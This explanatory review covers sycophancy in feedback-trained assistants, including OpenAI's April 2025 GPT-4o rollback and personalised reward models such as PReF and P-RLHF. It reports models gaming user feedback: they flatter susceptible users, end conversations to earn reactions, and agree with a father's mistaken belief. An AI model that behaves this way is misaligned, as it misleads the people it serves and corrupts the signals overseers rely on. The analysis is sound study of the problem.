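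Harmful behaviour also increased in all three sizes of Google's Gemma-2 that the team trained, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. That is small by current standards. A larger model would probably be better at inferring what a user is like, although its safety training might also be harder to undo.

Later work with real users supports parts of the argument. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes models trained to earn more "Love" reactions, which users can leave on a chatbot's messages. In a live test with randomly assigned users, a moderately trained model received 9.7% more of them than the original, and a more heavily trained one received 28% more. The more heavily trained model also began ending conversations unnecessarily, a sign that it had found a way to earn reactions without being more helpful. The test compared overall reaction rates, so it does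 not show whether either model treated susceptible users differently.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs ratings from users of Anthropic's Claude. Conversations that risked disempowering the user, for example by distorting her judgement, tended to receive a higher share of thumbs-ups than conversations in general. This suggests that real users, like simulated ones, give feedback that can be gamed, and the paper warns against training preference models on it. But the ratings applied to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better answer.

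*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traces sycophancy in fully open models mainly to stages of training that come before any preference data. Those stages might explain why a model flatters people in general, but they give it no information about which of a company's users will reward flattery.

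## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, after training it partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It flattered people so much that the company withdrew it within days. Williams and colleagues had used simulated users, but this update was to a product that 500 million people used each week. Outsiders cannot repeat the training, so most of what they know about the causes comes from OpenAI.

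According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday, staff could see a problem. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before a conversation. On Monday 28 April it began rolling ChatGPT back to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

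The version OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that the company went back only to a version from late March, because an older one would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. Their *New York Times* article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and the March version was one of them. OpenAI's first post on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the restored model as more balanced, which was true only in comparison with the April update.

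### Several rewards in one score

OpenAI's reinforcement learning uses several reward signals to score each new answer. They cover whether the answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's guide to how its models should behave), and whether users like it. The weight on each signal helps determine which behaviour training encourages.

The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and the other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company did not say how it weighted the signals, but invented numbers can show how this might happen.

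During the weekend of the rollout, a user mockingly asked ChatGPT whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and it replied that the idea "has potential". Suppose the primary signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If *w* is the share of the weight on thumbs, the totals are

$$\text{frank}=0.8(1-w)+0.4w,\qquad \text{flattering}=0.5(1-w)+0.9w$$

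| Weight on thumbs | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 40% | 0.64 | 0.66 |

The flattering answer gets the higher combined score once *w* passes 37.5%. The frank answer still scores 0.3 higher on the primary signal, but that signal now has less weight. Strong training can then turn a small difference in score into near-constant flattery, as Shapira and colleagues showed.

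With the same numbers, changes that look safe separately can fail together. OpenAI tests many adjustments independently and then combines them in one model. The candidate changes for this update included better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial by itself. If two changes each moved 20% of the weight to signals that favour agreement, the frank answer would still score higher after either change alone, but not after both. This is only one possibility, since OpenAI did not explain how the changes interacted.

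It is hard to tell how much the thumbs data was to blame. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and wrote that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. In its first post, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the teams who analysed the update found it had given too much weight to conversations that users had liked. These accounts are consistent, but neither post describes retraining the model without the thumbs signal, which would show how much difference the signal made.

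It is also unclear how new the use of thumbs data was. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post that borrows OpenAI's title, Willison was surprised that the company seemed to be using the ratings this way for the first time after collecting them for years. But OpenAI had said that it already used thumbs ratings, among other things, to teach its models. Perhaps the April change was to make the ratings a separate reward signal.

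### Why the checks failed

OpenAI had four main kinds of check before a launch:

| Check | What it looked at | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and usefulness, on fixed sets of questions | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidate versions |
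| Hands-on testing by staff | How the model feels to use | Some testers thought it slightly off |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small group of users | Users liked it |

None of these checks included a specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as mirroring and emotional reliance, but had not made their work part of the release process. Its Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, and Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. The safety evaluations were also poorly suited to detecting sycophancy, because they mostly looked for users who meant harm, and a person who asks for an opinion on a bad business plan does not mean harm.

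An A/B test gives a new version to some users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. This one measured thumbs ratings, among other things, and training had just rewarded the model for earning those ratings, so the test was not an independent check. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well in both training and the test, like the models that Williams and colleagues trained.

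Hill and Valentino-DeVries add that OpenAI tested a handful of candidate versions on users. Users preferred the answers from the version known inside the company as HH, and four employees said that users were also more likely to return to it daily. If users like flattery, choosing among versions this way will tend to favour the most flattering one, even if the engineers never rewarded flattery in training.

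Only a few expert human testers felt that something was wrong with the update. Its metrics were good, and OpenAI launched it despite the testers' concerns. The company later called this the wrong decision.

Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing and that some testers were more worried about the model's tone and style. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Three employees told them the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if that discussion took place outside the formal tests, but that would mean people at the company understood the problem better than OpenAI's post suggests.

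The evidence supports the claim that OpenAI used return visits to help decide which version to release. Semafor's *ChatGPT's latest model 'noticeably more sycophantic'* (2025) quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's broader conclusion that OpenAI was "optimizing for engagement", but neither OpenAI's posts nor the employees' accounts show that the company rewarded the model during training for bringing people back.

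### Memory

ChatGPT could already use what it remembered about a user, and OpenAI had been working on better memory for this update. The company wrote that memory sometimes makes the effects of sycophancy worse, but that it had no evidence that memory broadly increases it. This is weak reassurance, because OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. Willison, who already distrusted the memory feature, took the statement as a sign that memory might have contributed. Researchers have since measured memory's effect on sycophancy directly.

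### Would more control have helped?

In its first post, OpenAI offered more personalisation as part of its response. Users could already write custom instructions, and the company promised to let them also choose among several default personalities and give feedback that changed a conversation in progress. It argued that no single default could suit 500 million people.

That is a good argument about style. The loudest critics of the April update would presumably have turned the flattery off. But the users in the A/B test liked the new version and had no reason to change it. Someone who mistakes praise for an honest opinion wouldn't change it either, because he doesn't know anything is wrong.

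Settings and feedback during a conversation also differ as evidence of what a user wants. Suppose a user writes in her settings that she wants to hear when her plans are bad. This is better evidence of what she wants on reflection than a thumbs-up she gives while enjoying praise, because she wrote it before seeing a flattering answer. Feedback during a conversation has the same weakness as the thumbs data, though the assistant applies it only to the user who gave it.

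A choice of personality falls somewhere in between. Fortune (2025) notes that people say they want chatbots to be both accurate and friendly, and that this often leads to too much agreement. Someone who picks a friendly personality may only want a warmer tone, but experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that she could also get more agreement.

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less validating GPT-5 in August 2025, some users complained that it was cold and asked for the warmth back. By that autumn, users could choose personalities such as "candid" or "friendly". In October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) announced a default model that tailors its answers more closely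 to what a user has already shared, including in past chats.

So users can choose how an assistant sounds, but it still needs a minimum standard of honesty that applies whatever settings they choose. OpenAI promised users control only to the extent that it was safe and feasible, which allows for such a standard.

### What OpenAI changed

In its May post, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said it would treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good and it had only qualitative evidence against the model. It promised, too, to give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and publish the known limitations of each update.

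Three months later, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) reported, without giving details, that the company had changed how it used feedback and was improving how it measured long-term usefulness. OpenAI still tracked whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, which it took as a sign that ChatGPT was useful. But people had also kept returning to the March version that OpenAI restored, and people may return to an assistant because it flatters them.

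User feedback also continues to shape ChatGPT's tone. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) presents that model's more fluid conversation as a direct response to user feedback, which could mean anything from staff reading complaints to training the model on ratings.

The clearest change in training came with GPT-5. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a document on the model's safety tests, explains that the company scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. In the café example, this would penalise the flattering answer. With 40% of the weight on thumbs, a penalty of just over 0.02 would make the frank answer score higher again. Shapira and colleagues later analysed a correction of this kind mathematically.

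OpenAI then tested the models on a fixed set of messages that resembled real use and could draw out a sycophantic reply. Lower scores are better:

| Model | Sycophancy score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, latest version at the time | 0.145 |
| GPT-5, fast model | 0.052 |
| GPT-5, reasoning model | 0.040 |

In early tests on real traffic, the fast model gave sycophantic answers 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users. These are large improvements, and the live figures matter more because they come from ordinary conversations. But OpenAI did not publish the rates behind the percentages or explain what a score of 0.052 means in practice. It also did not say whether the same grader produced the training reward and the test results. If one grader did both, the model may partly have learned to flatter in ways the grader missed.

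### What the newer system cards measure

It is hard to tell whether the improvement lasted, because two more recent system cards don't let readers compare the models' flattery with GPT-5's. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August 2026 card for ChatGPT's new default models, has no section on sycophancy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, has a long section on alignment, with tests of whether the model obeys restrictions and whether it deceives users about its work, but none of that section's headings mentions sycophancy. OpenAI may well test for sycophancy without publishing the results.

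The published measure nearest to sycophancy is emotional reliance, which OpenAI added to its standard safety tests in October 2025, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. In the harder version of the test, simulated users hold long conversations with the model and try to draw out bad replies. The score is the share of the model's messages that comply with policy, so higher is better. In March 2026, OpenAI reported 0.945 for GPT-5.1 Instant, 0.952 for GPT-5.2 Instant and 0.992 for GPT-5.3 Instant. In August, it reported 0.961 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.989 for the model that Sol replaced, and considered the two largely comparable. These scores can't replace a sycophancy score, because a model could praise the soggy cereal café without encouraging emotional reliance.

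OpenAI has introduced some firm release rules. For example, GPT-6 Astra had to pass alignment tests before OpenAI's staff could use it widely as a coding agent. OpenAI adopted this rule after a security incident and because of the model's hacking abilities, so it is not evidence that the company would hold back a model for flattering people.

The August 2026 release is a closer parallel to April 2025, because OpenAI again had a warning from one kind of test and good results from live use. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.901 on simulated conversations about self-harm, a statistically significant drop from its predecessor's 0.967. OpenAI released it after finding no increase in undesirable responses in online experiments, and promised to investigate why the two kinds of test disagreed. It had a better reason to go ahead than in 2025, because it had checked whether the answers were bad rather than whether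 users liked them.

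## Reward models fitted to individual users

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI argued that no single default personality could suit 500 million people. The same argument applies to reward models, because a company that trains its assistant on one reward model settles every disagreement between users the same way for everyone. Several research groups have instead tried to fit the reward to each user from a handful of that person's choices.

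### What averaging does

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) describes a subjective question with two answers, where 51% of people prefer the first and 49% prefer the second. An assistant that always gives the first answer disappoints 49% of its users every time. An assistant that gives the first answer 51% of the time and the second 49% of the time disappoints every user about half the time. An assistant that knew which answer each user preferred could please them all.

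A shared reward model cannot capture differences between users, because it gives an answer the same score whoever is asking. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) proves that when such a model fits the data perfectly, the probability it predicts for a choice is the share of people who made that choice. If 70% of users always prefer the short answer and 30% always prefer the long one, the model predicts a 70% probability that any given user will pick the short answer. That is 30 points too low for the majority and 70 points too high for the minority. If the majority grew to 90%, the errors would be 10 and 90 points, so the model is most wrong about the people with the rarest tastes.

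When groups of users with different preferences are equally large, the averaged reward may suit nobody. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) simulated users who wanted a robot to go to different places in a maze. After training on the averaged reward, the robot settled on a wrong goal and served none of them well.

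Averaging across users does no harm when they agree. Barreto and colleagues show that in this case a model that distinguishes between users has nothing to gain and may need more data. Li and colleagues also accept that a shared reward can be reasonable for factuality and safety. But a record of choices does not show whether a disagreement is about taste or facts, and the methods below treat both the same way.

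### Inferring a hidden variable

Poddar and colleagues assume that a hidden variable *z* explains why people choose differently. The variable is a short list of numbers whose meanings nobody decides beforehand. A neural network called an encoder reads a few of a user's comparisons and outputs a probability distribution over *z*. The reward model takes *z* as an extra input, so the same answer can score high for one user and low for another.

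During training, the system takes some comparisons from one user, draws a value of *z* from the encoder's distribution and uses it to predict which answer that user preferred in another comparison. Training adjusts the encoder and the reward model together to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid D_u)}\big[\log P(y\text{ preferred to }y'\mid z)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid D_u)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

Here *D*ᵤ is the set of comparisons from user *u*, *q* is the encoder's distribution, and *y* is the answer that the user preferred to *y′*. The first term rises as the predictions improve. The second penalises *q* for being far from a fixed starting distribution, *p*(*z*), which makes the encoder less likely to overfit to a few choices. After training, the encoder can estimate a new user's *z* from her answers to a few comparisons, without changing the model's weights.

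The encoder's distribution also shows how uncertain the estimate is, so the system can ask the user about the pairs that would reduce that uncertainty most. In a simulated robot task, choosing pairs this way gave the same performance with half as many questions.

For language models, Poddar and colleagues measured how often the reward model correctly predicted a user's choice:

| Simulated users | Shared reward model | With the hidden variable |
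|---|---|---|
| Two who disagree about pets | 63.3% | 100% |
| Two who value helpfulness or honesty | 49.8% | 74.8% |
| Four who each value a different quality | 53.5% | 61.5% |

These results come from reward models built on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. With the larger Llama 2 7B, the figures for the second row were 47.2% and 76.4%. In that test, one user always chose the more helpful answer and the other always chose the more honest one. The team removed the pairs on which the two users agreed, so the shared model could do no better than chance.

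### Training a user model with the language model

P-RLHF, a method from Li and colleagues, adds a small user model to the language model. It trains the two together on people's choices using a version of direct preference optimisation, so it does not need a separate reward model. The user model turns the available information about a person into an embedding, a block of numbers that the language model processes before the person's message, as if it were a few extra words.

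One part of the embedding comes from any written description of the user. The other part depends only on who she is, and the system learns it from her choices:

$$e_u=e_0+o_u$$

Everyone shares *e*₀, and *o*ᵤ is the user's own offset. For large groups of users, Li and colleagues instead build each person's embedding as a mixture of 10 or 100 shared patterns, so that the model can learn about one user from others like her. Training uses every comparison twice, once with the user's own embedding and once with *e*₀ alone, so that the model learns a sensible default. Users outside the training data get this default, along with their written description if they have provided one, and the model cannot learn from their choices until engineers retrain it.

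Li and colleagues tested the method on PRISM, a dataset of conversations with 1,500 people from 75 countries. They compared it with ordinary training that used the same written descriptions, so any advantage had to come from the users' choices. GPT-4o judged the answers while role-playing each user. The personalised models won on 62–66% of 76 test messages, but this figure is inflated because ties counted as wins for both sides.

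In another experiment, Li and colleagues took ten people who had rated summaries of Reddit posts and replaced their choices with simulated ones, so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter one. For those three, the trained model produced empty summaries, even though the training data contained none, so it had extrapolated from the preference for shorter text. The researchers count this as a success, because a user who always prefers the shorter of two texts should, by the formula, like an empty one best. This output does maximise the fitted reward, but hardly anyone who prefers short summaries wants an empty one.

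### A few weights for each user

Reward factorisation gives each user a much simpler description. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, write the reward for user *u* as

$$r_u(x,y)=w_u\cdot\phi(x,y)=\sum_j w_{u,j}\,\phi_j(x,y)$$

The function *φ* scores an answer on several features and is the same for all users. The weights *w*ᵤ show how much user *u* likes or dislikes each feature. The usual Bradley–Terry formula links the resulting rewards to the user's choices. Barreto and colleagues developed the same design independently.

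PReF learns the features from users' choices, so nobody has to name them in advance. It starts with a table of which answer each user preferred, with a row for each user and a column for each pair of answers. It then fits a set of weights and a set of features that together reproduce the table. Fitting both at once is unstable because many combinations give the same predictions. For instance, doubling every feature and halving every weight leaves the predictions unchanged. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore start from a standard approximation of the table and add a penalty for large weights.

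For a new user, PReF keeps the features fixed and learns only the weights, using logistic regression, a simple method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. This works with little data because there are few weights to estimate. In one test, adding features beyond the sixth brought little improvement. PReF also chooses which pair to show next by picking the one for which its prediction is most uncertain. With this rule it needed 15 comparisons to reach an accuracy that took more than 40 with randomly chosen pairs. The system then uses the user's reward to steer or select the language model's answers, without changing the model itself.

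Shenfeld and colleagues report that 10 responses from a user are enough to personalise the answers. They tested PReF on 28 volunteers, who each compared 30 pairs of answers. The system learned from the first 15, and in the other 15 it set a default GPT-4o answer against a version adapted to the volunteer, without telling the volunteers that anything had changed. They preferred the adapted answer 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57.4% to 76.6%. So the best-known result used 15 comparisons per person, and the evidence for 10 comes from simulated users:

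| Method | After 5 choices | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PReF | 77% | 83% | 85% |
| Variational preference learning | 78% | 80% | 80% |

The table shows how often a language model playing the users preferred the personalised answer to the original. The two methods start at the same rate, but only PReF continues to improve after 10 choices.

PReF also did better than using people's own descriptions of what they want. Participants in PRISM had written instructions for the assistant, and a language model judged answers that followed them to be better than the standard ones 61.9% of the time, compared with 80.2% for PReF after 10 choices. People may find it hard to describe their tastes, though the data for this test included many synthetic ratings.

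### Do real users differ enough?

The volunteers' 67% is encouraging, but other tests on real people's choices have had much weaker results. In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) sorted 21 people who had rated Reddit summaries into two groups by taste and trained a reward model for each group. The shared model predicted 52.1% of choices correctly, and the two group models predicted 53.2% and 52.7%. All three are close to guessing, so the reward models may have been too weak to show what personalisation can do.

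Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) offer a better explanation in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, which compared eight methods on three datasets and found that the gain from personalisation depended on how much the users disagreed. On the Reddit summaries, the five busiest raters each sided with the majority on 81–87% of pairs, and nearly all the methods performed about equally well. The gains were large on P-SOUPS, a dataset of simulated users with opposite tastes.

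Dong and colleagues also found that training a separate reward model for each person was hard to outperform with plenty of data. A version of Li and colleagues' design, which also learns from other users, did better than separate models by up to 6%. But it only partly preserved the tastes of the user who disagreed most with the others, while a separate model preserved them well. Learning from similar users helps less when there are few of them.

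The volunteers in the PReF study may have had more to disagree about than the people who rated summaries, because their choices covered general questions, where there is more room for taste. The study did not measure whether the adapted answers remained accurate.

### Did he want it short, or did he want it to agree?

A hypothetical example shows what reward factorisation can get wrong. A father asks an assistant about his children's health and often mentions a mistaken belief, for example that sugar makes children hyperactive. Suppose the features in *φ* are brevity, technical detail and agreement with the user's view, each scored 0 or 1.

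In most of his comparisons, one answer is brief and agrees with him, while the other is long and corrects him, because corrections usually take longer to explain. He picks the brief answer 88% of the time. By the Bradley–Terry formula, his weights for brevity and agreement must add up to 2. In other comparisons, the answers differ only in technical detail, and he picks the plainer one 73% of the time, so his weight for technical detail is −1.

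His choices reveal the sum of the two weights and nothing about how to divide it. Four very different fathers would have made the same choices:

| What he likes | Brevity | Technical detail | Agreement | Picks brief agreement over long correction | Picks brief correction over long agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity only | 2 | −1 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| Agreement only | 0 | −1 | 2 | 88% | 12% |
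| Both | 1 | −1 | 1 | 88% | 50% |
| Brevity, and he dislikes being agreed with | 3 | −1 | −1 | 88% | 98% |

More comparisons of the same kind would not help. A thousand of them would only measure the sum more precisely.

The system still has to choose some weights, and PReF discourages large ones with a penalty based on the sum of the squared weights. For brevity and agreement, that sum is 4 in each of the first two rows, 2 in the third and 10 in the last, so the penalty favours the third row. The father therefore gets a positive weight for agreement even if he cares only about brevity. A brief agreement then scores 1 point more than a brief correction, so an assistant that always returns the highest-scoring answer will give him the agreement whenever it chooses between the two.

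A comparison between a brief correction and a long agreement would separate the two tastes, as the last column shows. If he picks the brief correction, the odds that he likes only brevity, rather than only agreement, rise by a factor of 7.4. Two such choices raise them by a factor of about 55. PReF's rule for choosing questions would select this comparison because, after so many pairs of the first kind, the difference between the two weights is the most uncertain part of its estimate. An assistant that learns only from the ratings people happen to give has no such rule and may never show him a brief correction.

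### Why the other users matter

That solution assumes that brevity and agreement are already separate features. PReF has to learn its features from other people, who may not differ in how they weigh the two. Suppose the training data includes every combination of length and agreement, but everyone who provided it gives the two qualities equal weight. A brief correction and a long agreement then appeal to them equally. The system could merge the two qualities into a single feature, "brief or agreeable", and still predict every choice just as well. A father who likes brief corrections and dislikes long agreement could then answer any number of questions without the system finding weights that fit him, because both kinds of response have the same value on the merged feature.

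Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, turns this into a general condition. The users' weights, taken together, must span every direction in the features that could change which answer is best for someone. It is enough that the matrix

$$G=\mathbb{E}_u\big[w_u w_u^{\top}\big]$$

has full rank, which means that no change to the features can go unnoticed by all users at once. In the example it does not have full rank. If every user gives brevity and agreement the same weight, then swapping one for the other leaves all their rewards unchanged.

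Kang proves that when the condition holds, a simple system that keeps refitting its model and favouring the highest-scoring answers has a total loss that stays below a fixed limit, however long it runs. When the condition fails, the loss grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds. In a simulation with ten users and ten features, nearly all the mistakes came early in a run of 400,000 rounds. The proof assumes that each user's best answer beats the runner-up by a clear margin and that the set of users is fixed, so it does not cover new users.

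Barreto and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion about collecting data. Some uncertainty about how well the model will work for other people remains however many comparisons each rater makes, but adding raters reduces it. They also fitted personal weights to features from an ordinary reward model, trained without distinguishing between raters, and the result predicted new users' choices no better than the shared model did. When the features came from training that did distinguish between raters, ten choices from a new user were enough to predict that user's other choices about 70% of the time. These users were simulated too, each with a like or dislike for each of 13 properties of a text.

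A company needs users who differ in how much they like brevity and how much they like agreement if it wants to distinguish the two preferences. But this variety also lets the system measure precisely how much each user likes agreement, and it can use that measurement to flatter them.

### Agreement as a learned taste

Suppose the separating comparisons show that the father belongs in the second row of the table, meaning that he picks the answer that agrees with him, whatever its length. The system has then fitted his preferences correctly, and it will repeat his mistaken belief that sugar makes his children hyperactive.

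Nothing in the objective prevents this. All three methods identify whatever best predicts the user's choices and then produce more of it. Shapira and colleagues treat agreement as a measurable property of an answer, so it can become one of the features, and a system can learn a weight for it just as it does for brevity. Like the café owner, the father may want the truth and believe he is getting it.

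The test with helpful and honest users shows how easily these methods treat honesty as a matter of taste. Poddar and colleagues kept only the pairs of answers on which the two users disagreed. To predict the choices of the user who favoured helpfulness, the reward model had to score the more helpful answer higher even though the other was more honest. This was a reasonable way to create disagreement for an experiment, but in an assistant it would mean giving less honest answers to people who had shown less interest in honesty.

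The empty summaries suggest how extreme this could become. If a user always picks the more agreeable of two answers, the same calculation implies that the best answer for her is the most agreeable one possible. The shared embedding in P-RLHF offers limited protection. Li and colleagues suggest that it can capture what users have in common on topics such as factuality and safety, but the training does not stop a user's own offset from cancelling it.

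In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, learning which users to flatter was an unwanted side effect, whereas a personal reward model is designed to learn what each user rewards.

Engineers could address this by adding an accuracy feature with the same weight for everyone. Barreto and colleagues note that their design makes it easy to add hand-made features for agreed standards such as safety and factuality. If a correct answer earned 3 extra points, it would outscore a wrong answer that agreed with the father, despite his weight of 2 for agreement. Unlike a penalty for agreement, this would not lower the assistant's score for agreeing with him when he is right.

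Removing agreement from the learned features is harder. They have no names, so Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4 describe them from the highest- and lowest-scoring answers, which produced labels such as "Informal vs. Formal". Many combinations of features and weights make the same predictions, so a taste for agreement may also be spread across several features, leaving no single one for an engineer to delete. An assistant could also still agree by leaving things out, which takes more complex remedies to prevent, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

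### The personalization tax

Personalisation can also damage abilities that no user asked the system to give up. Dong and colleagues call this the "personalization tax". They took a reward model that already judged safety and reasoning well and trained it further on the choices of individual users. They then tested it on RewardBench, a public set of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. Performance on safety and reasoning fell by up to 20%, but not on every dataset:

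| Dataset | Users | Pairs with any disagreement | How often each user sided with the majority | Safety and reasoning afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6, simulated | 100% | 51–59% | Much worse |
| Personal-LLM | 8, simulated | 87% | 33–93% | Much worse |
| Reddit TL;DR | 5, real | 49% | 81–87% | About the same |

The tax appeared on the two datasets where personalisation also improved predictions most. On the Reddit summaries, personalisation neither helped nor hurt much. Dong and colleagues attribute this to how much users disagree. If users mostly want the same thing, further training should change the model little.

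That is plausible, but the datasets differ in other ways. The Reddit choices come from real people and concern only summaries, while the other two datasets use simulated users and cover general requests. Three datasets are too few to show which difference matters. Simulated users are also perfectly consistent, unlike real ones, so the tax could be larger or smaller for an assistant whose real users disagree strongly.

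The users in P-SOUPS differ over how expert, informative and friendly an answer should be. None of these preferences is for unsafe answers or bad reasoning, so the damage was probably a side effect of changing the model's weights to fit them. Similarly, the models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained to sound warm made more factual mistakes.

Reward factorisation might avoid some of this, because it keeps the features fixed and learns only a few weights for each user. Dong and colleagues did not test it. A user's weights could still favour an unsafe answer if the system were not required to respect safety.

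### Who sets the limits

If some things should not depend on the user's taste, someone has to decide which. Kirk and colleagues propose three tiers of rules:

| Tier | Who sets it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| One | The law, with the company that provides the model responsible for applying it | Content that is very likely to be illegal, such as terrorist material or threats of violence |
| Two | The company that provides the model, or one that builds a product on it | Its own restrictions and requirements, such as a house style or a rule to present several views on contested topics |
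| Three | The user | Whatever she wants within the other two tiers |

A lower tier cannot override a higher one. A user can ask for a rude or sarcastic assistant, but if the model's provider has ruled out advice on making bombs, neither the user nor an app's developer can allow it. Kirk and colleagues want the assistant to refuse most requests that break a first-tier rule. If a request breaks a second-tier rule, the assistant could respond with a warning, an explanation or an offer of support.

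A weighted sum cannot guarantee this order. The 3 points for accuracy were enough for the father, but they would not be enough for a user whose weight for agreement is 5. To follow the rule that Kirk and colleagues propose, the system would first have to discard every answer that breaks a higher-tier rule and then use the personal reward to choose among the rest. The father could still get a brief, plain correction. This works only as well as the program that checks the answers can recognise false or misleading ones.

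It is less clear who would make that rule. The first tier does not cover telling a father that he is right about sugar, because that is legal. He is unlikely to ask for protection himself, since he doesn't know he is wrong. That leaves the second tier, where companies may choose to set limits, but Kirk and colleagues leave open which principles companies should use.

They assume that companies will act in good faith or that governments will regulate them. Good faith may not be enough when flattery brings users back, and OpenAI's written guidelines did not prevent the April 2025 update. Companies also cannot bind people who download an open model and run it themselves.

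Regulators would find it hard to inspect a system that treats every user differently and keeps changing. They could require companies to test their assistants with many different users' weights or profiles, without deciding what is true. Moving accuracy into the first tier would require the law to define which false beliefs an assistant must correct, and many people who want honest assistants would not want a government to decide that.

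## Describing a user by how they differ from others

A personal reward model requires a user's choices between answers, but a system can also learn about her from what she has written. Usually, a language model summarises her texts into a profile, which is often bland. One such summary described a film fan as valuing "strong acting, captivating storylines", which is true of almost everyone who watches films. Difference-aware user modelling tries to fix this by drawing on how a user differs from others as well as on her own history.

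Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Makes You Unique*, proposed describing a user by how they differ from others, and a method for doing so called Difference-aware Personalization Learning (DPL). To test it, they gave a language model some of a person's past Amazon reviews, had it write that person's review of another product, and compared the result with the person's actual review.

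### How DPL builds a profile

DPL first searches the user's past reviews for the eight most relevant to the new product. For each of the eight, it collects other people's reviews of the same product. An embedding model turns every review into a list of numbers, so that similar reviews get similar numbers, and a standard clustering algorithm uses these to sort the reviews into five groups. DPL sets aside the group that contains the user's own review and takes the most central reviewer from each of the other four.

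A language model then compares the user's review with those four and describes the differences in three respects. Writing style covers word choice and sentence structure, emotional style covers whether the tone is positive, negative or neutral, and semantic style covers how much information the review contains and how well it hangs together. After eight such comparisons, the model combines the descriptions *d*₁ to *d*₈ with the eight reviews themselves, *D*\*, into a single profile:

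$$\text{profile}=\text{Summarise}\big(D^{*};\,d_1,\dots,d_8\big)$$

Finally, the model writes the new review. Its input contains the profile, the eight past reviews, a description of the product, and the star rating and title of the user's real review. The same 14-billion-parameter model performs all ten steps without any training.

One of the paper's users gave the film *Aquaman* three stars in a review titled "A little too epic". DPL profiled the user as a conversational reviewer who gives personal impressions rather than detailed analysis and prefers Marvel's superhero films to DC's. In the generated review, the story was convoluted and the cast forgettable apart from Jason Momoa. The user had actually complained that the threat to mankind was too big and that both main villains were poor.

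### How much the comparison adds

Qiu and colleagues ran the test on 1,925 film reviews, 1,754 music reviews and 317 book reviews. ROUGE-1 measures how many single words the generated and real reviews share, and METEOR also gives credit for synonyms and word order. In the last column, a language model judges how closely the two match, on a scale from 0 to 1. These are the results for films:

| What the model receives besides the product, rating and title | ROUGE-1 | METEOR | Judge |
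|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.228 | 0.130 | 0.537 |
| Eight past reviews | 0.284 | 0.187 | 0.585 |
| Past reviews and a summary of them | 0.284 | 0.195 | 0.605 |
| Past reviews and a summary of the whole history | 0.283 | 0.194 | 0.610 |
| Past reviews and a summary that contrasts the user with one random reviewer | 0.287 | 0.195 | 0.605 |
| Past reviews, a summary and reviews by the most similar user | 0.283 | 0.193 | 0.607 |
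| Past reviews and DPL's profile | 0.294 | 0.199 | 0.613 |

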